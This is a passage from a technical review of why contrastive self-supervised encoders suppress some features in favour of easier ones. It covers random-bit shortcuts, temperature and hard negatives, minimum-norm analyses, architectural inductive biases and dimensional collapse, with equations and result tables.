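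Dufumier and colleagues connect this to a common theory of why contrastive learning finds object classes. According to that theory, augmented views of different images in a class overlap. A crop of one dog's ear could pass for a crop of another's, and since the encoder has to keep each dog's views together, such overlaps link the dogs. If every image also carries a random code that augmentation never changes, a view of one dog can pass for a view of another only if both dogs have the same code. With ten bits, each image has about 48 possible partners in all of CIFAR-10, and about five of them belong to its class. With 20 bits, most images have no possible partners.

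Neither conjecture explains which feature the encoder learns. An encoder that distinguished the pictures and ignored the random bits would reach about the same loss. The experiments never produced such an encoder, presumably because the bits are much easier to learn. Chen and colleagues made them easy to learn on purpose by giving each bit its own channel and repeating it at every pixel.

### Rebuilding the picture instead of matching it

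A variational autoencoder held up much better when Chen and colleagues trained one on MNIST with added random bits. The bits had little effect on how well the digits could be read out. A variational autoencoder compresses each image into a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the image from that list. Its loss combines the difference between the rebuilt image and the original with a penalty that keeps the lists close to a simple random distribution.

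Random bits affect autoencoders and contrastive learning differently because their objectives differ. An autoencoder's reconstruction error is summed over all pixels and channels, so reproducing the random bits perfectly lowers the error on the extra channels but leaves the error on the picture as large as before. Contrastive learning requires only enough information to identify the image, and any sufficiently distinctive feature can supply that.

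This robustness comes with much weaker representations, at least on photographs. The autoencoder that Dufumier and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 had a readout accuracy of 41.4% without random bits and 43.1% with 20 bits. SimCLR reached 79.4% on the clean images and was still well ahead with five bits. The autoencoder did better only once the bits had made contrastive learning fail almost completely. It probably uses much of its capacity on detail irrelevant to object class because it has to reconstruct every pixel. Increasing the penalty meant to make an autoencoder represent separate features separately did not help. Some later methods try to get the benefits of both approaches by adding a reconstruction task to contrastive training.

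### Artificial data and natural photographs

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their data are artificial and that they mainly studied losses with negatives. The BYOL results of Dufumier and colleagues partly address the second limitation.

The first is harder to settle. No natural feature is as convenient a shortcut as a RandBit code, which is present at every pixel, identical in both views and untouched by augmentation. The nearest equivalent is probably a photograph's colour histogram, and colour distortion already blocks most of that shortcut. RandBit shows what happens when such a shortcut remains available, but not how many remain in ordinary photographs after the standard augmentations. MultiDigits is closer to natural images because it needs no hidden code, only one object that is much larger than another.

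Researchers still rely on the demonstration. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026), a paper on embeddings of sound recordings, cites it as evidence for feature suppression but notes that it depends on manipulated inputs. *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (2024) applies the method to training on photographs and their captions, by adding the same meaningless identifier to a photograph and its caption. Because the identifier removes nothing from either one, if performance drops, the encoder must have learned the identifier at the expense of something useful.

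## Colour, shape and texture under the same loss

When an easy feature displaces the picture from an embedding, training may have stopped short of the lowest possible loss, in which case a better optimiser would bring the picture back. Robinson and colleagues proved that this displacement can also occur when the loss is already as low as it can go, and then no optimiser would help. They also trained 40 encoders to test whether a lower loss goes with a better representation.

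### What counts as suppression

Robinson and colleagues treat an image as the product of $n$ independent features, $x = g(z^1, \dots, z^n)$, where $z^1$ might be colour and $z^2$ shape. To see what an encoder does with feature $j$, hold $z^j$ at one value, let the other features vary, and record where on the sphere the embeddings land. This gives a distribution, $\mu(\cdot \mid z^j)$. The encoder *suppresses* feature $j$ if

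$$\mu(\cdot \mid z^j) = \mu(\cdot \mid \bar z^j) \quad \text{for every pair of values } z^j, \bar z^j$$

and it *distinguishes* the feature if the distributions for any two different values do not overlap at all.

If an encoder suppresses colour, red and blue objects have the same distribution of embeddings, so no classifier can recover colour from an embedding. If it distinguishes colour, red and blue objects occupy separate regions of the embedding space. An encoder does neither if the two regions partly overlap.

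Other definitions are much looser. In *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) count a feature as suppressed whenever no weighted sum of the embedding's numbers reproduces it exactly, even if the embedding contains the information. On their definition, an embedding that records a hue's exact position on the colour wheel still suppresses the feature "close to either red or cyan", because those hues are opposite each other on the wheel and no weighted sum is high at both. Readout experiments measure something between these extremes.

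### Two encoders at the same minimum

Robinson and colleagues' theorem, their Proposition 1, is that an encoder that suppresses a feature and one that distinguishes it can both reach the lowest possible loss, if every feature is uniform on a sphere like the one that holds the embeddings. The proof takes the limit of infinitely many negatives, where the loss, apart from a constant, is

$$\mathcal{L}(f) = \frac{1}{2\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - f(x^+)\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}_{x}\log \mathbb{E}_{x^-}\, e^{f(x)^\top f(x^-)/\tau}$$

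Here $x^+$ is the positive and $x^-$ a random negative. The left-hand term measures alignment and the right-hand term uniformity.

Suppose every image shows one arrow, whose hue is a point on the colour wheel and whose direction is a point on the compass. Hue and direction are independent and uniformly distributed, and augmentation changes neither. The embedding is a two-dimensional vector of length one, so it is a point on a circle.

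One encoder outputs the hue and suppresses the direction. Like the encoder that sorted photographs by hue, it is perfectly aligned and perfectly uniform, so by the theorem of Wang and Isola no encoder can achieve a lower loss at any temperature. By the same argument, an encoder that outputs only the direction and suppresses the hue reaches the same minimum.

An encoder can even reach the minimum while suppressing both features, by outputting the sum of the two angles. Augmentation leaves the sum unchanged, and the sums cover the circle evenly. But arrows of any given hue point in all directions, so their sums fall all around the circle. The sums for arrows that point in any given direction do too, because those arrows come in all hues.

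The assumption of uniformity lets the encoder copy a feature straight to its output. For a continuous feature, the assumption is mostly a convenience. If most arrows were red, an encoder could stretch the red part of the colour wheel until the embeddings were evenly spread again. Stretching cannot spread a feature with only a few values over the whole sphere. With 128-dimensional embeddings and a temperature of 0.5, an encoder that encodes only colour, with ten equally common values, cannot bring the limiting loss below 0.38, while a perfectly even spread gives about 0.02. Proposition 1 does not cover such an encoder, because it could still lower its loss by also learning another feature.

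The size of the output matters just as much. In the proposition, a single feature is enough to fill the whole sphere. If the arrow encoder has four numbers per embedding, it can give two to hue and two to direction. At a temperature of 0.5, the limiting losses are:

| What the encoder outputs | Numbers per embedding | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| The same point for every image | 2 | 2.00 |
| Hue | 2 | 0.82 |
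| Direction | 2 | 0.82 |
| Sum of the two angles | 2 | 0.82 |
| Hue, with two zeros added | 4 | 0.82 |
| Hue and direction, equally weighted | 4 | 0.47 |

If the encoder outputs only two numbers, it can represent either feature and get the same loss. With four, an encoder that represents both features gets a clearly lower loss than one that leaves half its output unused. In principle, an encoder could fill the larger sphere with hue alone by winding the hues densely around it, but it would have to send almost identical hues to distant points, which a real network is unlikely to learn. The later proofs that augmentation isolates content avoid the tie between features by giving the encoder's output as many dimensions as the content it has to recover.

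*Multi-modal contrastive learning adapts to intrinsic dimensions of shared latent variables* (2025) analyses models such as CLIP, which learn to match images with captions, when the temperature is also learned. It shows that InfoNCE cannot distinguish between continuous representations in which image and caption match exactly. It also proves that the minimisers adapt to the number of dimensions the shared features need. This agrees with the arrows, where the encoder does best by using both features once it has room for them.

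### Local minima or several global ones

Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations*, had already offered a different explanation. They start from the best encoder with a small output, which is too small to hold all the information. They then pad its embeddings with zeros to match the output length of a larger encoder. This is the "hue, with two zeros added" encoder in the table. The zeros change none of the similarities, so the loss stays the same. The gradient along the new coordinates is also zero, because every embedding has the same value there. Training the larger encoder can therefore stall at a point where it represents no more than the small one.

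Li and colleagues also calculate that the lowest achievable loss hardly changes once embeddings have more than about 200 dimensions. An encoder stuck at such a point may therefore have a loss very close to the lowest achievable.

They usually call these points local minima, but they prove only that each is either a local minimum or a saddle point. Small changes to the encoder can lower the loss at a saddle point but not at a local minimum. The arrow encoder is at a saddle point. Moving a tenth of each embedding's squared length from hue to direction lowers the loss from 0.82 to 0.70. Gradient descent would eventually escape, though it might take a long time because the slope at the saddle point is zero.

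Their experiments support the explanation more strongly than the proof does. On Colourful Moving-MNIST, the dataset of digits drifting over photographs, SimCLR's readout identified 14.9% of digits. Enlarging the embeddings to 512 or 1,024 numbers raised this only to about 16%, although the arrow example suggests that a larger output should help. A network trained on labels for both digit and background identified 93.0%.

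Li and colleagues then added a second task, filling in missing patches of the image. When the encoder trained on both tasks from the start, the digit readout reached only 24.9%. When it trained on the patch task alone for the first 30 of 200 passes through the data, the readout reached 88.3%. The combined loss was the same in both runs once both tasks were in use, so the difference must come from the encoder's starting point. An encoder that already relies on the background is apparently hard to retrain, even when it has to reconstruct pixels that belong to digits.

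The two explanations are compatible but lead to different predictions. If suppression occurs only because training gets stuck before reaching the minimum, encoders that get closer to it should represent more features. If the loss has several minima, a lower loss doesn't guarantee that an encoder represents any particular feature. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* attributes which minimum training reaches to gradient descent's bias towards simple solutions.

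### Trifeature and STL-digits

To test whether a lower loss helps, Robinson and colleagues used Trifeature, an image dataset that Hermann and Lampinen built for experiments on networks trained with labels (*What shapes feature representations?*, 2020). Each image shows one of ten shapes in one of ten colours and one of ten textures, tilted by up to 45 degrees and placed at a random position. The dataset has 100 versions of each of the 1,000 combinations, or 100,000 images in all.

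Robinson and colleagues trained 33 encoders on these images with SimCLR. They left out the colour shifts and greyscale conversion so that colour remained a shared feature. Across the encoders, lower loss correlated with fewer readout errors on colour and more on shape and texture.

Their other dataset, STL-digits, resembles the one Chen and colleagues made by laying digits over ImageNet photographs. Each image is an STL-10 picture with nine copies of one handwritten digit on it. Across seven encoders, a lower loss went with a better readout of the digit and a worse readout of the object. Digit and object errors had a strong negative correlation.

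These correlations count against the idea that suppression is only a failure to minimise the loss, but they are weaker evidence than they appear. Robinson and colleagues trained the encoders at different temperatures or with different weights on hard negatives, but computed every loss at a temperature of 0.5. Some encoders had therefore trained on exactly the loss used to compare them, and others on a quite different one. The correlations show that a low loss and a poor readout of shape can occur together, but not that shape became harder to read out from any one encoder as its own loss fell.

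Colour's advantage is easy to understand because a linear classifier can read colour perfectly from networks with random weights, as Hermann and Lampinen found. Shape was the next easiest to read and texture the hardest. Robinson and colleagues, however, found texture ahead of shape in every case. Cropping may explain the reversal. Hermann and Lampinen designed the textures to be recognisable from a ten-by-ten-pixel square, so almost any crop of the object preserves its texture, while many crops cut off part of its outline.

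Li and colleagues report a milder case in photographs of faces, where nobody had added an artificial feature. They compared SimCLR's readouts with networks trained on labels:

| Training | Ethnicity | Gender | Age group |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 61.7% | 78.1% | 43.9% |
| Labels for ethnicity only | 69.4% | 76.8% | 42.1% |
| Labels for the attribute tested | 69.4% | 92.5% | 55.5% |

SimCLR's embeddings were hardly better for predicting gender and age than those of a network trained only to classify ethnicity. Li and colleagues conclude that ethnicity suppresses the other two attributes, but only partly, which they attribute to the overlap between them. All three attributes affect how a face looks, whereas a digit overlaid on a photograph is unrelated to it.

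### Lower temperatures and harder negatives

Robinson and colleagues changed which features the encoder learned by making the matching task harder, either by lowering the temperature or by favouring negatives that the encoder currently finds similar to the anchor. A parameter $\beta$ sets how strongly the sampling favours them. On Trifeature, a high temperature or a small $\beta$ gave good readout of colour and poor readout of shape and texture, while a low temperature or a large $\beta$ did the opposite. On STL-digits, harder negatives improved the readout of objects but worsened that of digits. At the easiest settings, objects were harder to read from the trained encoder than from an untrained one.

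The advantage moves because temperature changes how the loss weights the negatives. If an encoder registers only colour and places the ten colours as far apart as possible, it cannot distinguish a red triangle's positive from the tenth of its negatives that are also red. These red images receive 51% of the weight on the negatives at a temperature of 0.5, 97% at 0.2, and practically all of it at 0.05. At low temperatures, training therefore consists almost entirely of separating images of the same colour, which the encoder can do using shape and texture but not colour.

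Proposition 2 describes the extreme case. Let $S$ be a set of features, and suppose that each anchor meets only negatives with the same values of $S$ as its own. The limiting loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_S(f) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(f) + \mathbb{E}_{x}\log \mathbb{E}_{x^-}\!\left[\, e^{f(x)^\top f(x^-)/\tau} \;\middle|\; z_-^S = z^S \right]$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$ is the alignment term from before, and $z^S$ and $z_-^S$ are the values of $S$ in the anchor and the negative. Under the same assumption of uniform features, every encoder that minimises this loss suppresses $S$.

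To see why, let $S$ be colour. The loss contrasts red images only with other red images, so it is lowest when they spread evenly over the whole sphere. The same is true of blue images. The distribution of embeddings is therefore the same for red as for blue, which is the definition of suppression.

So the adjustment that forces an encoder to learn shape also removes the training pressure to keep colour. Real training is less extreme, because low temperatures do not restrict the negatives to a fixed set. Once the embeddings of red and blue triangles start to overlap, a blue triangle becomes a very similar negative for a red one, and the encoder can again lower its loss by using colour. This may be why the experiments show one feature gaining at another's expense, rather than the easiest feature disappearing completely.

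Temperature probably affects how training proceeds more than its end result. In Proposition 1, the same encoders are optimal at every temperature. *Understanding InfoNCE* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in its own theory, where temperature leaves the final target unchanged and alters only how sharply the loss responds to small differences in similarity.

Because both adjustments only exchanged one feature for another, Robinson and colleagues then proposed implicit feature modification, which perturbs the embeddings during training so that the encoder cannot rely on the features it already uses. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) leaves this trade-off in place but trains in stages and combines the features from all of them. At each stage, it draws an image's negatives from the cluster that earlier stages assigned it to.

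### Negatives that are similar and negatives that are equal

The best recent test of this reasoning uses sound recordings matched with captions. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* begins with a model that had a large amount of speech added to its training data. Its accuracy rose from 13.3% to 89.4% at recognising spoken keywords but fell from 34.8% to 21.1% at recognising emotion in a voice. Adding another 29,428 clips, all with captions describing vocal sounds or emotions, made no difference. A typical caption mentioned a man yelling with ducks nearby, and the model could match it to the right clip from the sound of the ducks.

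A much smaller collection of 7,442 clips did help. Its actors speak the same twelve sentences in six emotional tones. The words rarely distinguish one clip from another, so the model has to use the tone of voice. Training on these clips raised emotion accuracy to 50.8% and lowered keyword accuracy to 84.5%. Part of the gain in emotion accuracy may come from the test, which also uses acted speech with matched sentences.

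Two further experiments kept the 29,428 clips and changed only the negatives or the captions. The first filled each batch with clips of similar scenes, which made the negatives harder in the usual sense. Emotion accuracy was 22.2%, compared with 23.1% for random batches. The second replaced the 25,392 original captions with 16 short ones that named only the tone of voice. Emotion accuracy rose from 22.1% to 31.0% on average over three runs, and keyword accuracy fell from 93.0% to 90.3%. However, the new captions act much like labels, and the gain was only about two points on a collection of improvised speech.

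This supports Proposition 2 and shows that the simpler advice to use harder negatives has limits. The proposition requires the easy feature to be the same for all candidates. Two captions about similar scenes still differ in some detail, so the model can use that detail and ignore the voice.

Findings on temperature are more mixed. *Learning by Shifting* (2026) reports that, on time series, linear readout accuracy varied by less than half a point across temperatures of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0. This is compatible with the Trifeature results, since average accuracy over ordinary classification tasks could stay level while individual features became easier or harder to decode.

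*Breaking the Geometric Bottleneck* (2026) found a large effect in the opposite direction. A small network learned from a larger one with a supervised contrastive loss, which treats all images of a class as positives. Raising the temperature from 0.05 to 1.0 increased readout accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 24.0% to 33.9%. The paper attributes this to low temperatures packing the 100 classes into too few dimensions. The labels in the loss already make the network separate the classes, so a low temperature causes this packing without bringing out any neglected feature.

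Hard negatives can also introduce a shortcut. Search systems often train on hard negatives that look relevant to a query but are not, and language models now write some of them. *When Hard Negatives Hurt* (2026) warns that the system may then learn to recognise model-written documents and score them by source instead of relevance.

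## Why training settles on the easy features

If several encoders reach the same lowest loss, something other than the loss decides which of them training finds. Near-ties are probably common, even without the evenly distributed features that Robinson and colleagues assumed. Luthra, Yang and Galanti (2025), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning*, compare a close relative of InfoNCE with a supervised loss that differs only in leaving images of the same class out of the negatives. With $C$ classes of equal size, they prove, the two losses never differ by more than

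$$\log\left(1 + \frac{e^2}{C-1}\right)$$

which is 0.007 for 1,000 classes. They offer this as a reason why contrastive learning finds object classes without labels. But the bound holds for any division of the images into 1,000 equal groups. The supervised loss is lowest when all the images in a group share one embedding and the groups lie as far apart as possible. An encoder that registers only which of 1,000 object classes an image belongs to is therefore within 0.007 of the lowest possible contrastive loss, and so is one that registers only which of 1,000 equally common shades dominates it. This applies at a temperature of 1. At 0.1, $e^2$ becomes $e^{20}$ and the bound is too loose to be of use.

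The leading explanation for the choice is simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient-based training to find simpler solutions among those that fit equally well.

### A class feature and its rivals

In *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, Xue, Joshi and colleagues study a model simple enough to solve exactly. Each image is a vector

$$x = y\,\phi_1 v_1 + y_{\text{sub}}\,\phi_2 v_2 + \rho\,\phi_k v_k + \xi$$

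where the $v$'s are perpendicular directions of length one and $y$, $y_{\text{sub}}$ and $\rho$ are each +1 or −1 at random. In their example, $y$ is the class, dog or cat, and $y_{\text{sub}}$ is the subclass, fluffy or not. The third term is an irrelevant feature such as the background, which might be grass or forest. There are $K-2$ irrelevant features, and each image has one of them, picked at random. The constants $\phi$ set how strong each feature is. Augmentation redraws the noise $\xi$ and leaves everything else alone.

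The encoder is linear, $f(x) = Wx + b$, with $p$ outputs. In place of InfoNCE it minimises the spectral contrastive loss, which is easier to analyse:

$$\mathcal{L} = -2\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)^\top f(x^+)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)^\top f(x^-))^2\big]$$

The first term is lower when positive pairs are more similar, and the second grows when random pairs are anything but perpendicular.

Xue and colleagues use the minimum-norm solution as a stand-in for simplicity bias. This solution is the encoder with the smallest sum of squared weights among all those with the lowest loss.

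Leaving out the noise, suppose that the encoder gives each feature its own output. The loss then splits into one term per feature. For a feature with variance $\lambda$ and squared weight $g$, the term is

$$-2\lambda g + \lambda^2 g^2 = (\lambda g - 1)^2 - 1$$

This is lowest at $g = 1/\lambda$, where it equals −1 for any variance. Representing a weak feature therefore lowers the loss as much as representing a strong one, but requires larger weights.

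Take four features and four outputs. The bias $b$ acts as the weight on a fifth feature, a constant equal to 1 in every image, so five candidates compete for four places:

| Feature | Variance (mean square for the constant) | Squared weight needed |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 |
| Subclass | 1 | 1 |
| First background | 0.9 | 1.11 |
| Class | 0.64 | 1.56 |
| Second background | $v$ | $1/v$ |

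Any four of them give a loss of −4, so the loss doesn't determine which one is left out, but minimizing the norm does. If $v$ is 0.8, the squared weights add up to 4.36 without the class and 4.67 without the second background, so the minimum-norm encoder drops the class. If $v$ is 0.5, the sums are 5.11 and 4.67, so it keeps the class and drops the second background. The two sums are equal at $v = 0.64$.

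This is an instance of Theorem 5.1, which holds with high probability when the input has far more dimensions than there are training images. If the class feature is not among the $p$ features with the largest variances, the minimum-norm encoder gives it zero weight, although another encoder with the same loss represents it. With five outputs, only an encoder that represents all five features reaches the new minimum of −5. Similarly, in the arrow example, an encoder with two outputs had to represent either hue or direction, while one with four could represent both.

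Xue and colleagues trained the linear encoder by gradient descent with the class feature's variance set to 0.64. The encoder's weight on the class feature dropped once the rival feature's variance exceeded 0.64. When the two variances were equal, some runs learned the class feature and others did not.

"Easy" here means only having a large variance. That definition fits a large digit next to a small one fairly well, but not the colour fringes produced by a lens, which networks learned to detect even though they barely change the pixels.

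### When a larger embedding does not help

Theorem 5.4 covers a harder case with two conditions. Augmentation slightly disturbs the class and subclass but preserves the irrelevant features, and there are so many irrelevant features that each training image almost certainly has one that no other image shares. The minimum-norm encoder then gives the class no weight, however many outputs the encoder has.

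The loss appears to be the main reason the encoder ignores the class feature in this case. Suppose that each of $n$ images has a private feature that augmentation doesn't change, and that augmentation adds noise to the class feature. The private features already distinguish all the images and match perfectly across views. Any weight on the class feature would only make the two views of an image differ. In this small example, every encoder with the lowest loss ignores the class feature, so the minimum-norm condition isn't needed to exclude it.

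This explains why Li and colleagues gained almost nothing by enlarging the embeddings on Colourful Moving-MNIST. The dataset's photographic backgrounds vary enough to act as private features, and augmentation without colour distortion leaves their colours intact, so the remedy is to disturb the backgrounds.

Wen and Li (2021), in *Toward Understanding the Feature Learning Process of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning*, had proved the opposite, favourable case. Each image in their setup combines sparse features, which each appear in a small fraction of images, with dense noise that is unique to that image and much larger overall. They use stochastic gradient descent to train a network with one layer of nonlinear units.

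Without augmentation, the two views of an image are identical, including their noise. Noise is more useful for matching them than sparse features are, because it differs between any two images while sparse features recur. Training brings the loss close to zero, but an image's embedding then points in almost exactly the same direction as the embedding of its noise alone, and linear classifiers fail on these embeddings.

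Wen and Li's augmentation, RandomMask, splits the pixels at random into two halves and gives one half to each view. The noise in one half is independent of the noise in the other, so it no longer matches across the views. A sparse feature spreads over many pixels, so the network can detect it from either half. Training again brings the loss close to zero, but the network now learns the sparse features and nearly ignores the noise. Wen and Li call this feature decoupling. They also saw signs of it in real networks trained on CIFAR-10. Training with cropping alone left dense mixtures of colour in the learned features, while adding colour distortion removed some of these mixtures and gave much cleaner edges and shapes.

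Wen and Li's proof follows the network through training instead of assuming that it ends at the minimum norm. But it simplifies the problem by making all the sparse features equally strong and equally common, so none can crowd out another. Wen and Li also raise the units' activation thresholds by hand on a schedule.

### Wider networks and added labels

Xue and colleagues tested the effect of embedding size on CIFAR-10 images with two random bits in an extra channel. They call animals and vehicles the classes and the ten usual categories the subclasses. Always guessing "animal" would give a class accuracy of 60%. The network was ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, at several widths:

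| Network | Embedding size | Class accuracy | Subclass accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width 4 | 32 | 86.73% | 34.38% |
| Width 4, last block 16 times wider | 512 | 94.09% | 58.12% |
| Width 64 | 512 | 96.82% | 71.96% |
| Width 128 | 1,024 | 97.65% | 76.69% |

Widening the whole network also makes it more capable, so the second row is the most informative. The network in that row has the same embedding size as the one in the third but keeps the early layers narrow, and it achieves about 63% of the gain in subclass accuracy. But a larger embedding would probably also help on images without random bits, so some of the gain may be unrelated to suppression. On CIFAR-100 with one random bit, increasing the width from 4 to 128 raised accuracy on the 100 fine categories from 11.67% to 38.51%.

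Another remedy, which requires labels, is to add a supervised contrastive loss. In the linear model, giving the two losses equal weight breaks the tie. Representing the class then lowers the loss by 1, compared with 0.25 for a background, so the model represents the class regardless of its variance. On MNIST with random bits, the combined loss raised digit accuracy from 61.21% to 79.37%.

The supervised loss has a counterpart to this failure, called class collapse, in which the encoder separates dogs from cats but merges fluffy dogs with smooth-haired ones. Xue and colleagues prove that every encoder with the lowest supervised loss gives all training images of a class the same embedding. New images of a class can still get different embeddings, because the inputs have more dimensions than there are training views. The training data therefore never vary along some directions, and the weights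 along those directions can take any value without changing the loss. Some values recover the subclass almost perfectly, but the minimum-norm encoder sets these weights to zero and loses the subclass.

Combining the losses also helped here. On CIFAR-100 with one random bit, the supervised loss gave 28.13% accuracy on fine categories and 61.10% on the broader groups that served as its labels. The unsupervised loss gave 34.11% and 52.32%. A mixture with 80% of the weight on the supervised loss beat both, with 35.72% and 63.94%, though on the fine categories it was less than two points better than using no labels.

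### What the architecture makes easy

Whether a feature is easy also depends on the network. *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (Saunshi, Ash and colleagues, 2022) argues that no theory based only on the augmentations and the loss value can explain why contrastive learning works.

In the simplest example, an input is a list of +1s and −1s, and the label depends only on the first few entries. Augmentation multiplies all the other entries by one random factor between 0 and 1. This disturbs only the irrelevant entries, but it never changes their signs, so an encoder that can compute signs can undo it completely.

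| Encoder | Contrastive loss | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed to keep the label | 4.939 | 100% |
| Constructed to lose the label | 4.939 | 50% |
| Trained nonlinear network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| The same, with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Trained linear encoder | 5.134 | 99.5% |

The linear encoder has the highest loss in the table but nearly perfect accuracy. It cannot compute signs, so it can exactly match only the entries that augmentation does not change. The nonlinear network gets a lower loss partly by using the irrelevant entries.

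Weight decay, which penalises large weights, improved the nonlinear network's accuracy by 15 points at almost the same loss. But in the model of Xue and colleagues, small weights cause the encoder to lose the class. A preference for small weights therefore helps or harms depending on whether small weights can represent the wanted feature.

Saunshi and colleagues also prove a general version, which assumes that augmented views of different images never coincide and that the embedding has few dimensions compared with the number of images. Under these assumptions, for any encoder there is another with an equal or lower loss but close to 50% accuracy on a balanced two-class task. The proof constructs it by randomly reassigning the embeddings among the images. This keeps each image's views together and leaves the overall spread unchanged, but mixes the two classes. Unlike the theorem of Robinson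 and colleagues, this result doesn't require evenly distributed features or a very large number of negatives.

The condition nearly holds in practice. For each CIFAR-10 class, the team trained a network to identify which of the class's 5,000 images an augmented view came from, and it was right more than 99.5% of the time. This challenges the theory that contrastive learning finds classes because a crop of one dog could pass for a crop of another. However, the encoder that contrastive training produces may still give such crops similar representations, even if another network can be trained to tell them apart.

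To compare real architectures, the researchers added a few pseudorandom "hash pixels" scattered across each image, which guarantee that views of different images never coincide. The Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, which process images as patches, reached a much lower loss than ResNet-18 but classified objects barely better than chance. ResNet-18 ignored the added pixels and classified as well as before. RandBit codes did damage convolutional networks, probably because they fill whole channels, where a convolution can detect them at any position. With the full set of SimCLR augmentations and no hash pixels, the three architectures behaved alike, but removing random cropping made them diverge. On news articles, an encoder that only averages word vectors reached about 90% accuracy under every augmentation tried, while a Transformer's accuracy often got worse as its loss fell.

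In *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, HaoChen and Ma (2022) prove that an encoder of limited capacity recovers the groupings in the data that suit its architecture and ignores many others. The result also explains how an embedding can be useful even when it has far fewer dimensions than the data have clusters.

*The Loss Is Not Enough* (Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues, 2026) also finds that architecture matters most when augmentation is weak. The paper assumes that a few hidden factors generate each image. If positive pairs can differ in every factor, an encoder that minimizes the InfoNCE loss recovers the factors up to a rotation. But if one factor never changes within a pair, an encoder can lower its loss by shrinking the factors that do change, so recovering the factors faithfully no longer minimizes the loss.

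In simulations with a general-purpose network, a linear function of the embedding explained 100% of the variation in the true factors, but only 6% when one factor was fixed, even though the network's input was simply the factors themselves. With an encoder built to invert the process that generated the data, the share was still 99%. Nobody has such an encoder for photographs, so this shows only that the right architecture could make up for poor augmentation. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 beat a Vision Transformer, which beat a plain network of about the same size. A convolutional network would probably win under most kinds of training, but its lead over the plain network grew considerably when cropping was removed, as in the experiments of Saunshi and colleagues.

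### From the minimum norm to gradient descent

Xue and colleagues prove their theorems for the minimum-norm encoder, but they do not prove that gradient descent reaches it. Minimising the spectral loss is equivalent to approximating a matrix by the product $W^\top W$, a long-studied problem. Some researchers have found that gradient descent favours small norms under certain conditions, while others argue that rank describes the bias better than norm in deeper networks. In the linear model, as weight decay shrinks towards zero, the encoder with the lowest penalised loss approaches the minimum-norm one. Whether gradient descent reaches that encoder without weight decay remains an open question.

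Training might end up nearby because of how the weights grow in its early steps. While the weights are small, each feature's weight grows exponentially at a rate proportional to the feature's variance. By the time the weight on a feature with variance 1 has grown 1,000-fold, the weight on one with variance 0.8 has grown about 250-fold, and the weight on the class, with variance 0.64, about 83-fold. Once the faster-growing features fill all four places, the loss is at its minimum and there is no gradient to increase the weight on the class. This is only a sketch, since a slower-growing feature may still take up part of a place unless the starting weights are very small.

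*Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Learning under Imbalanced Data* (2026) proves a similar result for features that occur at different frequencies. In the first stage of training, the weights grow faster in the directions of common features, and rare features are harder to capture. By the end of training, each neuron aligns strongly with some features and only weakly with the rest.

Such results show which features a network learns first, but it can later lose them. Xue and colleagues prove that, under the supervised loss, gradient descent learns the subclass early if the subclass feature has a large enough average value. When they trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with only the broad groups as labels, accuracy on the fine categories rose for about 200 passes through the data and reached around 80% for some of them. It then fell, while accuracy on the broad groups did not. They have no proof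 of why the network unlearns the fine categories. In their linear simulation, the decline began almost exactly when the part of the gradient that limits similarity between random pairs had grown as large as the part that pulls positive pairs together.

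## Embeddings that use few of their dimensions

In the linear model of Xue and colleagues, the encoder drops the class because stronger features have already filled its outputs. Real encoders can also lose features while some of their outputs go unused. Jing and colleagues found an example in SimCLR, whose 128-dimensional embeddings undergo dimensional collapse even though negatives push them apart.

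### Reading the spectrum

Checking the 128 numbers one at a time would not reveal this, because every number can vary while several move in step. Suppose an embedding has two numbers that each have variance 1 and are always equal. Their covariance matrix, which records how each pair of numbers varies together, is

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The singular values of a covariance matrix are the variances along a set of perpendicular directions, listed from largest to smallest. Here they are 2 along the diagonal and 0 perpendicular to it, so the embeddings vary along only one direction although each has two coordinates.

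Jing and colleagues computed the 128 singular values on ImageNet's validation images and plotted them in descending order on a logarithmic scale. The curve dropped steeply near the end, to values close to zero. A linear classifier can still use information in a direction with very little variance by giving it a large weight. But noise easily obscures that information, and the usual penalties on large weights discourage the classifier from using it.

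### Augmentation that outweighs the data

One cause appears even in an encoder with a single linear layer, $z = Wx$. Jing and colleagues treat augmentation as random noise added to $x$ and use a version of InfoNCE based on squared distances, without scaling the embeddings to length one. With very small training steps, the weights follow

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = WX, \qquad X = \Sigma_{\text{data}} - \Sigma_{\text{aug}}$$

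$\Sigma_{\text{data}}$ is the covariance of the differences between images, with the most weight on pairs that the encoder finds similar. $\Sigma_{\text{aug}}$ is the covariance of the differences between two views of one image, with the most weight on images whose views the encoder matches poorly. Variation between images makes the weights grow, and variation between views makes them shrink. If $X$ stays fixed, the solution is

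$$W(t) = W(0)\,e^{Xt}$$

For example, if two features each have a data variance of 1, and augmentation adds a variance of 0.2 to the first and 1.5 to the second, their entries in $X$ are 0.8 and −0.5. At $t = 5$, the weight on the first has grown by a factor of $e^{4}$ (about 55), and the weight on the second has shrunk to $e^{-2.5}$ (about 0.08) of its starting value. If the two weights began equal, the first feature now has about 440,000 times as much variance in the embedding as the second.

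$X$ changes with the embeddings during training. As the encoder gets better at matching views, both covariances shrink and the weights change more slowly, so the exact factors matter little. The sign of each entry in $X$ matters more, because a feature disappears if it varies more under augmentation than between images.

Augmentation is often meant to make the encoder drop a dimension. If colour distortion changes the hue of a photograph more than hue varies between photographs, a linear encoder will drop hue, which is partly why SimCLR uses colour distortion. Losing a dimension does harm only if a later task needs it.

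### Layers that amplify differences

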